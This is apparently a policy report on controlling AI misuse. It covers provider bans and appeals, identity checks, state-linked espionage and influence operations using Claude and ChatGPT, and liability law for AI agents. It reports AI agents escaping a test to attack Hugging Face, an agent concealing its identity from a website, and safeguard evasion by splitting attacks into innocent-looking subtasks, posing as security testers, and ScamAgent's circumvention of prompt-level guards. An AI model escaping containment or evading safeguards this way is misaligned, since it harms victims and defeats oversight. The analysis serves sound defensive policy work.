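The first check is usually a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories such as harmless or possibly harmful. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt before it reached Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. If a classifier flagged a prompt, Anthropic either refused it or passed it to a weaker model.

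OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes similar rerouting for risky cybersecurity requests, with a record of which model answered. Rerouting is a milder penalty than refusal, because a customer flagged by mistake still gets an answer. But the customer needs to know about it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first secretly limited how well Fable could help with AI research, then changed the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

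A single request may reveal little about what a customer is doing, so providers also review whole accounts. OpenAI may limit access during a review if an account's activity passes certain thresholds. Its investigators said at an event OpenAI hosted that they use AI agents to look for suspicious patterns.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme asks people who do high-risk security work to verify their identity, and the most specialised models need a separate approval. For its Daybreak programme, OpenAI also considers what the applicant wants to do and whether it would help defenders. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for defensive work. These "know your customer" checks cover few people, and OpenAI says it wants very few users to need them.

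### The espionage campaign Anthropic found in September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They broke into a handful of them.

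Their software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

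Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It says the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, which suggests that the pattern of activity revealed the attackers when individual requests had not. At its peak, the software carried out several operations a second.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated and banned accounts as it found them. It told the authorities and industry partners, and contacted affected organisations "as appropriate". The public found out in November.

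Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell whether it ran for days or months before anyone noticed. The report also leaves out the number of accounts, the victims' names and technical clues that other companies could look for in their own records. Readers have to take the attribution to China on trust. By contrast, the FCC's August 2026 order named nine phone companies and listed the traceback requests they had missed.

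Some secrecy protects victims, but Anthropic has since shown that it can publish more. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) names the malware used by a suspected Russian espionage group that hijacked hotel Wi-Fi, and cites a Microsoft report on the same method.

### The influence operations OpenAI reported in October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, covers one group of accounts from Russia and another from Iran. Both groups used VPNs, which hide a user's location. The Russian group used them to get around OpenAI's ban on access from Russia.

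The Russian group ran the Social Research Center, a supposed research organisation with real employees in Latin America who apparently did not know who they worked for. Its main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But they mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

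The Iranian group invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets.

Neither Antoniuk nor Bot Mutiny reports what first drew OpenAI's attention. The Iranian operation's articles appeared for more than a year, from July 2025 to October 2026, although ChatGPT may not have helped with the earliest ones. The Russian operators claimed to have sent schools in Lima a fake official email in May 2026, five months before OpenAI's announcement.

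OpenAI banned the accounts and informed the relevant authorities. The Social Research Center lost a useful writing tool, but the bans could not close it. Its employees had produced most of its original content themselves.

Outsiders can check more of this case than of the espionage campaign, because propaganda has to appear in public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes screenshots in which Instagram gave Iran as the location of a supposed American journalist's account. OpenAI did not name the outlets, but NPR identified two. Stories matching the Lima email appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. The evidence linking this material to particular ChatGPT accounts remains private. OpenAI also warns that the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

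An outside check also supported an earlier OpenAI report. In August 2026 the company exposed a Russian operation involving the International Burke Institute, which claimed a long list of expert affiliates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* found that the list included at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

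OpenAI still decides which cases the public hears about. When OpenAI exposed foreign accounts posing as Americans opposed to data centres, CyberScoop noted that the company was not neutral, because it had been raising money to build data centres.

### What the ban counts show

Anthropic publishes its ban totals every six months. The table uses Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), its January 2026 and August 2025 editions, and *Platform Security* (2025), also from Anthropic. The appeal figures for late 2025 are quoted from No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts. The last column is a calculation.

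| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | about 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic does not give totals by reason, so the increase could reflect more abuse, more customers, better detection or people opening fake accounts in bulk. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists both repeated usage policy violations and opening an account from an unsupported country as grounds for a ban, so the total includes people who may have done nothing harmful.

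The share of appeals that succeeded tripled, which suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more people, but this share doesn't measure the error rate for all bans. If every unappealed ban was correct, about 0.4% of bans in early 2026 were wrong. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans were wrong. The truth is probably in between, because innocent customers have more reason to appeal, but some give up or open another account.

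OpenAI does not appear to publish comparable totals for bans, appeals and reversals. Neither company publishes an estimate of the abuse it misses, which would be more useful than those totals for judging whether the system works. Nobody outside a model provider sees a sample of its traffic like the one TransNexus uses to estimate robocall rates.

### How banned customers return

OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called Stop News in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reported that the company had banned more of the operation's accounts, and that the operation was also making videos with other companies' AI tools. Phone companies removed by the FCC come back under new names too, but the removals at least apply across every American network, whereas a ban by OpenAI does not affect the customer's account at Anthropic.

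Some abusers use several providers from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) called this increasingly common, and the February 2026 edition noted that abusers may use different models at different stages of their work. Like bans, refusals don't stop abusers from using other providers. According to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, a group linked to Chinese law enforcement carried on with other tools after ChatGPT refused to help.

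Criminals can also use someone else's account. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes attackers who stole AI access keys from a victim's software vendors and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check would not have helped, because the key belonged to a real customer. The provider would have had to notice a change in how the key was used.

### Whether the open-weight lag makes blocking worthwhile

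A banned customer can also switch to an open-weight model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that these models trail the best closed ones by about half a year in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka compared general benchmark scores and put the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

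Epoch's estimate is the better guide to hacking. It implies that the best open-weight models of October 2026 were about as capable as the closed models of March or April 2026. The espionage campaign used a model available in September 2025, so a group with enough computing power could probably now run a similar campaign without any provider's permission. The group would not have to write all the software, because Anthropic says free frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of what those attackers built. Polishing a propaganda article with an open-weight model is easier than running such a campaign.

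The lag therefore protects people only from abilities unique to the newest models. That can still be valuable. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in common software, a six-month lag gives the software's makers a chance to fix them before criminals can download an equally good model. Strict identity checks make the most sense during that period. Once anyone can download a comparable model, the checks burden honest customers as much as before but hold back fewer criminals.

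Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the extra safeguards work. Fable only became generally available in June, and the report covers only abuse that Anthropic detected.

Bans on ordinary models have some value too. The Russian and Iranian operators used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, so they evidently preferred it to running a model themselves. A ban slows them down, at least until they open new accounts. But each ban also gives them a reason to move somewhere nobody monitors their use. OpenAI learned about the Lima email only because the operators wrote their reports in ChatGPT.

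### Compulsory customer checks for cloud companies

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep details such as their names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A company with an approved programme for preventing abuse could have been exempt from the identity checks.

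The department did not finish the rule before the administration changed. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting requirement. He left in place a 2021 order that called for the identity checks, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

The proposal covered services on which customers can run software of their choice, so it probably would not have applied to a company that only sells access to its own model. But it would have helped with people who leave Claude for an open-weight model. They may still need to rent a powerful computer, and the cloud company would have had to identify them if they were foreign.

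Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggested checking only customers who buy enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. This would exempt most customers but miss most abusive agents, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

Identity checks would probably stop careless offenders more often than spies. A government that can set up a research centre with unwitting employees can also find someone with genuine documents to open an account, much as John Spiller put a phone company in his stepfather's name. Checks would still make it harder to open hundreds of accounts, because each would need a different person or a convincing forgery.

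### Sharing abuse reports between providers

Anthropic and OpenAI both pass information to the authorities, and Anthropic also shares it with industry partners "where appropriate". In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes both companies, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The forum's public description of the agreement does not mention a common list of banned customers, and AI providers have no equivalent of the FCC's database for checking whom another provider has removed.

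Reporting is compulsory for one kind of abuse. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they discover to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. This duty is relatively easy to carry out because possessing the material is illegal and software can recognise known images. Hacking is harder to identify because a request to scan a network for weaknesses might come from a criminal or from the network's owner.

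A shared blacklist would make it harder for banned customers to move to another provider, but it would also spread mistaken bans. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months. If other providers had copied them, those customers could have lost access to several services and might have had to appeal to each one.

Sharing evidence about an attack seems safer than sharing customers' names. A provider could pass on the malware, web domains and internet addresses involved, and other providers could check their own records before acting. If providers did share identities, they should have to tell one another when an appeal succeeds.

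### Objections from customers and security researchers

Better abuse detection usually requires storing more of what customers write. Everyone who used Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic store their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent evaluators withheld their private test questions for this reason. Others could not test the model fully because its safeguards led it to refuse prompts or pass them to a weaker model.

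Abuse controls are a particular problem for security researchers, who need to find the same flaws as attackers. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems sometimes flag legitimate work. Safeguards on hosted models also hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack.

Customers can pass an identity check and still be refused access. A security researcher described this happening at OpenAI in a post on the company's forum, *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. OpenAI's support staff reportedly said they could not escalate the problem. This is one person's account, but it shows why an appeal needs to reach someone who can change the decision.

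No AI Lockout complains that ordinary users get only "a form and silence". A fair process would at least give a reason and a deadline for a reply, as the FCC does before it removes a phone company. During an active attack, when advance warning would be a mistake, the provider could suspend the account first and explain afterwards. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in six months, about 2,200 a day, so it would need many reviewers or a quick way to sort simple cases from difficult ones.

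## Who pays when a network or an agent does harm

Closing an account or blocking a phone company can stop a fraud, but it doesn't return the victim's money. The fraudster has often spent it or moved it abroad, so the victim's best hope of repayment may be a company that the fraud passed through. Singapore and Australia have set rules for when banks and phone companies should pay. American courts and lawmakers are now working on the same question for AI agents.

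### Singapore: the bank pays first, then the phone company

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on December 16, 2024. It is a set of guidelines from the country's financial and telecoms regulators rather than an act of parliament. It applies when a victim follows a link to a fake website and enters login details, which the scammer then uses to take money without the victim's permission.

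Banks and the larger e-wallet companies have these duties:

- For 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token on an account, they must prevent high-risk actions such as raising the transfer limit.
- They must send immediate alerts about token activations, high-risk actions and outgoing payments.
- They must run a 24-hour reporting line and give customers a "kill switch" that freezes the account.
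- Since June 2025, they must also watch for accounts that someone is rapidly emptying, and block or hold the transfers.

The phone companies' duties cover only text messages. They must block any text that displays a sender's name, such as a bank's, unless it comes from an authorised bulk-messaging company. They must also filter all texts for known phishing links.

Suppose a customer gets a text at 9 p.m. that appears to come from her bank and links to a fake site. She enters her login details and a one-time code there. The scammer activates a new token on his own phone, raises her transfer limit and takes S$20,000.

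The first step is to check the bank's conduct. If it let the scammer raise the limit at 9:30 p.m., it broke the 12-hour rule and should repay the full S$20,000. If the scammer instead waited until morning, while she slept through the alerts, and the bank met all its duties, the next step is to check the phone company's conduct. If the phone company accepted the text from an unauthorised messaging company, it should repay the S$20,000. If it also met its duties, as it could have if the link was too new to be on any list, she bears the whole loss. She can still take the bank to a dispute resolution centre or sue.

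The companies never share a loss under this order, despite the framework's name. If both broke their duties, the bank pays for the whole loss. The regulators put banks first because banks look after the customer's money. This order makes claims simpler, but it gives the phone company less reason to be careful.

The framework excludes scams in which the victim makes the payment, such as fake investments and romance scams. It also excludes malware and cases where the victim gives a password directly to the scammer, for example over the phone. It would therefore not cover an AI agent that phoned people and talked them into revealing their passwords.

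These exclusions leave most scam losses outside the framework. According to the Singapore police, people lost about S$59 million to phishing in 2024, out of total scam losses of S$1.1 billion. Total losses fell from S$522 million in the first half of 2024 to S$456 million in the first half of 2025. The framework can't have caused most of that S$66 million fall, which was larger than a full year's phishing losses. Banks had also begun to phase out one-time passwords sent by text in 2024, so even a drop in phishing alone would be hard to attribute to the new rules.

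### Australia: reasonable steps and shared losses

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, covers more kinds of scam and company. The first sectors the government chose were banks, phone companies, and digital platforms that provide social media, paid search advertising or direct messaging. AI providers are not on that list, though the law lets the minister add sectors.

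A company in one of these sectors must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. It must also report them, respond to customers' complaints, and keep policies for doing all this. Codes for each sector are meant to spell out the steps. When the law passed, the maximum penalty for the most serious breaches was the greatest of about A$52.7 million, three times the benefit from the breach, and 30% of the company's turnover during the breach.

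A victim first complains to the company, then to an independent complaints body, and can also sue. As in Singapore, a company that met its duties does not have to repay the victim. But the Australian law allows several companies to share a loss. If the bank in the earlier example had ignored a suspicious transfer and the phone company had let through a text it should have blocked, each could pay part. Both would then have a reason to improve, though someone would have to decide how much each had contributed to the loss.

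The duties bind a company only after the minister designates its sector. In late 2025 the Treasury was consulting on designations and codes and planned to phase in the system from mid-2026. It is too early to measure the law's effect. Reported scam losses in Australia fell by about a quarter in 2024, before the law passed, so a further fall would not by itself show that the law was working.

### Who "accesses" a website, the agent or its user?

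The United States has no comparable system for AI agents. A website can try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Under the provision that Amazon used against Perplexity, an AI company, the website must show that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information. A private plaintiff must also show at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

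Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the customer's computer and has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon when the customer asks. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out. The assistant did not identify itself, which made it harder to block. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

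The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order on August 4, 2026. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the court that the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or an organisation, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore had to decide who was using the tool to enter Amazon's computers. It concluded that the customer was, because only the customer's browser communicated with Amazon. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions, but on these facts the court did not count that as Perplexity gaining access.

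The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so the court resolved any ambiguity against liability. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. It reached the same result under California's similar law.

The decision concerned only a temporary order, and Smith expressly left open what would happen if a company had more control over its agent, or if someone sued under tort law, the part of civil law that deals with compensation for harm. In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman warns that a software provider could still become the legally relevant actor by crossing "some undefined and currently invisible line".

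That distinction could depend on where the browser runs. Some services, including OpenAI's cloud browser, send requests from the company's own machines. A website could argue that such a company gains entry itself, even though the customer makes the same request and sees the same result as with a browser on their own computer. It would be odd for liability to depend on this detail, but the court's reasoning gives companies an incentive to run agents on their customers' computers, where websites would find them harder to recognise.

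The ruling also leaves customers at legal risk. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against customers. He thinks websites need some power to keep out hostile software but tend to claim more than they need.

### When nobody meant the agent to break in

In the Perplexity case, a customer told the agent what to do, but the Hugging Face attack involved no customer, and no OpenAI employee told the agents to break in. The CFAA is hard to apply to such cases because it requires intent.

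Techdirt compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that spread out of control and disabled parts of the early internet. A court convicted its creator, Robert Morris, under the CFAA. But Morris wrote and released the worm himself, while OpenAI's agents found their own way out of a test. Techdirt reports that commentators generally think the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents probably did not violate the CFAA. It adds that the incidents did less damage than the worm.

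Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Civil law may partly fill this gap in criminal law, because a person can be liable for carelessness without intending any harm.

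California's suit against OpenAI will test this. The state sued on November 16, 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The defendant is the developer, and the allegation resembles negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. OpenAI could respond that its precautions were reasonable or that it could not have foreseen the attack. The second defence looks difficult because a security alert had led staff to agents in the same test two weeks earlier, and the staff let the test continue.

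### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration prefers this kind of case to new regulation. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On October 9 a White House task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it did not specify the consequences if they failed to do so.

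Existing law does not provide a single standard or a single defendant. A victim might sue a developer for negligence or for selling a defective product, or sue the operator for using an agent carelessly, and the defence would depend on the claim. Eastland reports that few precedents establish who must pay for an agent's actions or how careful a developer has to be.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, is more optimistic about the courts. At a Senate hearing on September 30, he argued that state tort law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, and that the FTC could use its power against unfair and deceptive practices. But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm even if it took reasonable care.

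Courts can adapt, but only after someone has suffered harm, found a defendant and paid for a lawsuit. Developers may wait years to learn what counts as reasonable care. That is a weakness in the White House's approach, because the threat of a lawsuit works best when a company knows what would make it lose.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to settle the matter. The table shows the main ones.

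| Proposal | Who would be liable | Standard | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senate, 2025) | Developers | Product liability, including failure to take reasonable care | The design and warnings were reasonable |
| Trump America AI Act (Senate draft, March 2026) | Developers and the companies that deploy AI | Duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm | The company took care, or could not have foreseen the harm |
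| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senate, October 2026) | Operators | Knowledge that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage | The operator did not know |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senate, October 2026) | Developers | Lack of reasonable safeguards, if they knew or should have known the agent could hack | The safeguards were reasonable, or there was no reason to expect hacking ability |
| CLAIM Act (House draft, October 2026) | Developers | Strict liability | The agent did not cause the harm |

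The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, directly addresses the gap in the CFAA. It would amend that law and allow both criminal charges and civil claims, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Both state attorneys general and the federal government could bring cases.

Before announcing the bill, Hawley said it would cover "reckless" design. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk. The standard for developers that 葉 describes is closer to negligence, because it includes risks a developer should have known about. This difference matters most in criminal cases. Murphy said executives could go to prison, which is a severe penalty for misjudging which safeguards are reasonable. A civil claim for compensation seems a better fit for a standard close to negligence.

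Distinguishing between operators and developers makes more sense. Operators often cannot inspect the model, so it would be harsh to punish them for an ability the developer failed to discover. But an operator who knows that an agent is attacking other computers and keeps it running does not have that excuse.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, published a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A third party, such as a company hacked by someone else's agent, has no contract with the developer. Stanciuc reports that a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. The victim would therefore not need to prove that the developer did anything wrong, but would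 still have to connect the harm to the developer's agent.

The older AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin, treats AI systems as products. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* lists defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about a product among the grounds for suing. Individuals and federal and state attorneys general could sue. They would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, according to the committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. That rule would help when an attack goes unnoticed for months, as some attacks involving Anthropic did. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025) argues that Hawley's approach would set back American AI and the economy.

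The Trump America AI Act would place a duty of care on AI developers and the companies that deploy their systems. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the bill would override some state AI laws but might leave many general consumer protection laws in place. A company could then face both the new federal duty and the state lawsuits that a single federal standard was meant to replace.

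### Would Section 230 protect an agent's maker?

Section 230, which protected Comcast's spam filtering, also protects online services from many lawsuits over what their users post. Its best-known sentence bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from someone else. If a user posts a false accusation on a social network, the victim can sue the user but usually not the network. A developer might try to use Section 230 as a defense too.

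This protection applies only if the claim treats the company as a publisher or speaker and the content comes from another party. Under the law, a company is also a source of content if it is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing that content.

When an agent breaks into a computer or empties a bank account, the first condition is not met, because the victim is complaining about an action rather than something the company published. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue Snap over a speed display in its app because their claim concerned the product's design rather than anyone's posts. Similar reasoning could apply to a claim about an agent's poor safeguards.

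Messages are harder to decide. If an operator writes a scam email and tells an agent to send it to 1,000 people, the platform could argue that it only delivered the operator's words. If the operator just asks for "an email that gets people to pay" and the model writes it, the provider helped create the content and would have a much weaker argument. The provider would also find it hard to argue that its model only rearranges what users and websites supply if the false statement appears in none of those sources.

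*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court recently held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which the court described as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves. German law has no Section 230, so the decision doesn't show how an American court would rule, but it illustrates why a company that generates an answer looks less like a carrier of other people's words.

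Section 230 never blocks federal criminal prosecutions, so it would be no defence to a criminal charge under the CFAA. Its protection for filtering would not cover harm from an agent that the platform allowed to run. Section 230 probably protects companies when agents pass on a user's own words, but gives them little protection for what agents write or do themselves.

### Liability for all harm

If Section 230 does not settle the matter, Congress could choose among three broad designs. The simplest is to make a company pay whenever its agent causes harm, as the CLAIM Act would do for developers. Desai argues in *‘Strict liability’* that this would shift the risk from the public to the companies seeking to profit from AI.

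Making providers pay for all the harm their agents cause would encourage them to find precautions that lawmakers have not thought of. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider's agents cause $10 million of harm a year, and a new check costing $2 million a year would prevent $6 million of it. The provider would adopt the check because its total costs would fall from $10 million to $6 million. Nobody would need to write a rule or decide in court whether the check was reasonable.

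This works only if victims can prove which agent harmed them. If they can prove it for just 10% of the harm, the provider would pay $1 million without the check and $2.4 million with it, including the cost of the check, so it would save money by skipping the check.

Harm by an agent can be very hard to prove. HaystackID points out that the records may be split across the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems. A victim may see none of them. Agents that use open-weight models on private machines may leave no provider records, and their developers may be impossible to identify or sue. Strict liability would then fall mainly on the companies that keep good logs and admit their mistakes. A partial remedy is to require companies to keep logs and let courts presume the missing facts against a company that deleted its logs.

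Strict liability can also lead companies to refuse innocent customers. Suppose a provider earns $20 from each of 1,000 security researchers, one of whom will cause $50,000 of harm. The expected cost is $50 per researcher, so the provider would lose money by serving them. It could charge $50 more and keep the researchers willing to pay, but many would switch to a free open-weight model, perhaps including the one who causes the harm.

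A court judgment does little to deter a small AI agent company that can't pay it, just as an uncollectable fine does little to deter a small phone company. Compulsory insurance would provide money for victims and give insurers a reason to check a company's safeguards. But insurers have little past data on agents and might charge honest start-ups more than they could afford.

Britain has tried something close to this design for bank transfers. Since October 2024, banks and other payment companies have had to reimburse most customers whom scammers trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving companies split the cost equally. The rule has exceptions, including for grossly negligent customers. It covers many of the losses that Singapore leaves out, and proof is easier than it would be for agents because both companies have a record of the payment.

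The case for strict liability is strongest when an agent does something nobody asked for, as at Hugging Face, because the developer has the most control over that risk and there may be no human wrongdoer to sue. The case is weaker when a criminal misuses an agent, because the developer would be paying for someone else's decision, which it may have been unable to predict.

### Liability for failing a stated duty

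Singapore and Australia chose a second design, in which a company pays only if it failed to do something the rules required. When the duties are specific, a company knows in advance what it must do, and a victim can win without understanding how the whole system works. In the S$20,000 example, the bank's records would show whether it had enforced the 12-hour delay.

If the law requires a provider to answer a trace request within a day, a regulator can penalise it for not answering without proving that an answer would have prevented a particular theft. Deciding who should repay the victim is harder. Making a company cover every loss after any breach would be simple, but unfair if the breach had nothing to do with the loss. One compromise is to presume that the breach caused the loss and let the company disprove it, since the company has the records.

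The obvious drawback of this rule is that victims pay when everyone has complied. In the earlier example, a provider that adopted the required check would leave other people to bear $4 million of harm. It would also have no financial reason to adopt a second check that cost $1 million and prevented another $2 million of harm, unless the rules required that one too.

Specific rules quickly become outdated. For example, a duty to block known phishing links does little against an agent that creates a new link for each victim. A general duty to take "reasonable steps" can cover new methods, but it lacks the certainty that specific rules were meant to provide. Australia combines broad duties with detailed codes and aims to get both advantages, which depends on regulators keeping the codes up to date.

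Over-blocking is less likely under a duty to carry out specific checks than under strict liability, because a company can accept a risky customer once it has done the checks. Companies can still over-block if the duty is vague and the penalty is large. Small companies also benefit from knowing what they need to buy or build, although a fixed cost burdens them more than it does OpenAI or Google.

### Immunity for companies that comply

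A third approach would protect a company from lawsuits if it follows an approved set of practices. This goes further than the second approach. A Singapore bank that met its duties owes nothing under the framework, but the customer can still sue it on other grounds, which full immunity would prevent.

Supporters of immunity can argue that uncertainty about liability discourages useful work. A small platform might not survive a lawsuit even if it won, and investors might avoid it for that reason. A company might also share more information about an attack if that information could not be used as evidence against it. Immunity also rewards companies for joining a tracing system or adopting a standard before the law requires it.

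The main objection to giving companies immunity for following a standard is that they would have little reason to do more than it requires, even when they know it is no longer good enough. Large companies would also have a strong incentive to influence the standard. Lingo said it had followed industry standards when it vouched for the fake Biden calls, and a badly written immunity rule might have ended the case against it.

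Immunity for blocking is easier to justify than immunity for causing harm. A provider that suspects an agent of emptying bank accounts may need to stop it before it can be certain. But if customers cannot sue, the provider may be careless about blocking honest ones. Australia's law limits this risk by protecting a company only for action it takes in good faith while it investigates. The action must be proportionate, the company must reverse it promptly if it finds no scam, and the protection lasts for at most 28 days. A similar rule for agents would let a provider act quickly while keeping it responsible for harm it failed to prevent.

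## Which duties could fall on which AI company

Suppose an operator rents a voice agent to phone 20,000 people, pose as their bank's fraud department, and talk them into reading out the one-time codes that approve payments. The agent listens, composes replies and speaks them during the call. This is feasible. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, an experimental system that combined a language model with synthetic speech and a phone connection, and extracted sensitive information from people at substantial rates. Another system, ScamAgent, remembered the conversation, broke a malicious goal into smaller steps and got round prompt-level safeguards.

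Five companies each see a different part of the fraud and could intervene before this operator gets a victim's money: the model provider, the voice-agent platform, the originating and terminating phone companies, and the bank.

### Following the calls from the model to the bank

The model provider receives the agent's instructions and, at each turn, a transcript of what the victim just said. It may never receive the number dialled or the number shown to the victim.

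The provider's main difficulty is that a real bank might send almost the same instructions, because banks phone customers about suspicious payments. A request for a one-time code is a warning sign, but the agent could ask for "the number on your screen" instead. Much of the difference between a genuine call and a fraudulent one is who the operator is, and the provider may not know that if the account belongs to the platform.

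The provider could refuse to generate the next reply, which would end the call. A mistaken refusal could cut off a bank's genuine warning while a thief was emptying the customer's account. Closing the platform's account would be worse, because it would cut off service to every clinic and restaurant on the platform. If the platform attached a customer code to each request, the provider could ask it to stop just one operator. But that operator could still switch to another provider or an open-weight model. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, but this probably matters little here, because a three-minute phone conversation takes much less ability than breaking into a network.

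The voice-agent platform usually has the most information: the operator's account and payment details, the instructions, the list of people to call, the phone number they see and the transcripts. It can also check the campaign once instead of 20,000 times, because every call would start from the same page of instructions. At three minutes each, the calls would produce 1,000 hours of conversation, but an employee could read that page in a few minutes, then phone the bank on its published number and ask whether it had hired the operator.

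A mistake at that stage would delay an honest campaign by perhaps a day, which is much less harmful than cutting off a call. The platform would have to repeat the check whenever the instructions changed, or the operator could get harmless instructions approved and then replace them. The operator could also try a less careful platform or build a voice agent from free software.

Even a home-made agent needs a phone company to put its calls on the network. The FCC's 2026 proposal on customer checks, *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls*, describes these originating providers as "best positioned" to stop illegal calls, because they can screen customers before they make any calls. Providers are less well positioned when the customer is an agent platform, because they see one large business whose calls include reminders, sales pitches and fraud, and they don't listen to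 the calls.

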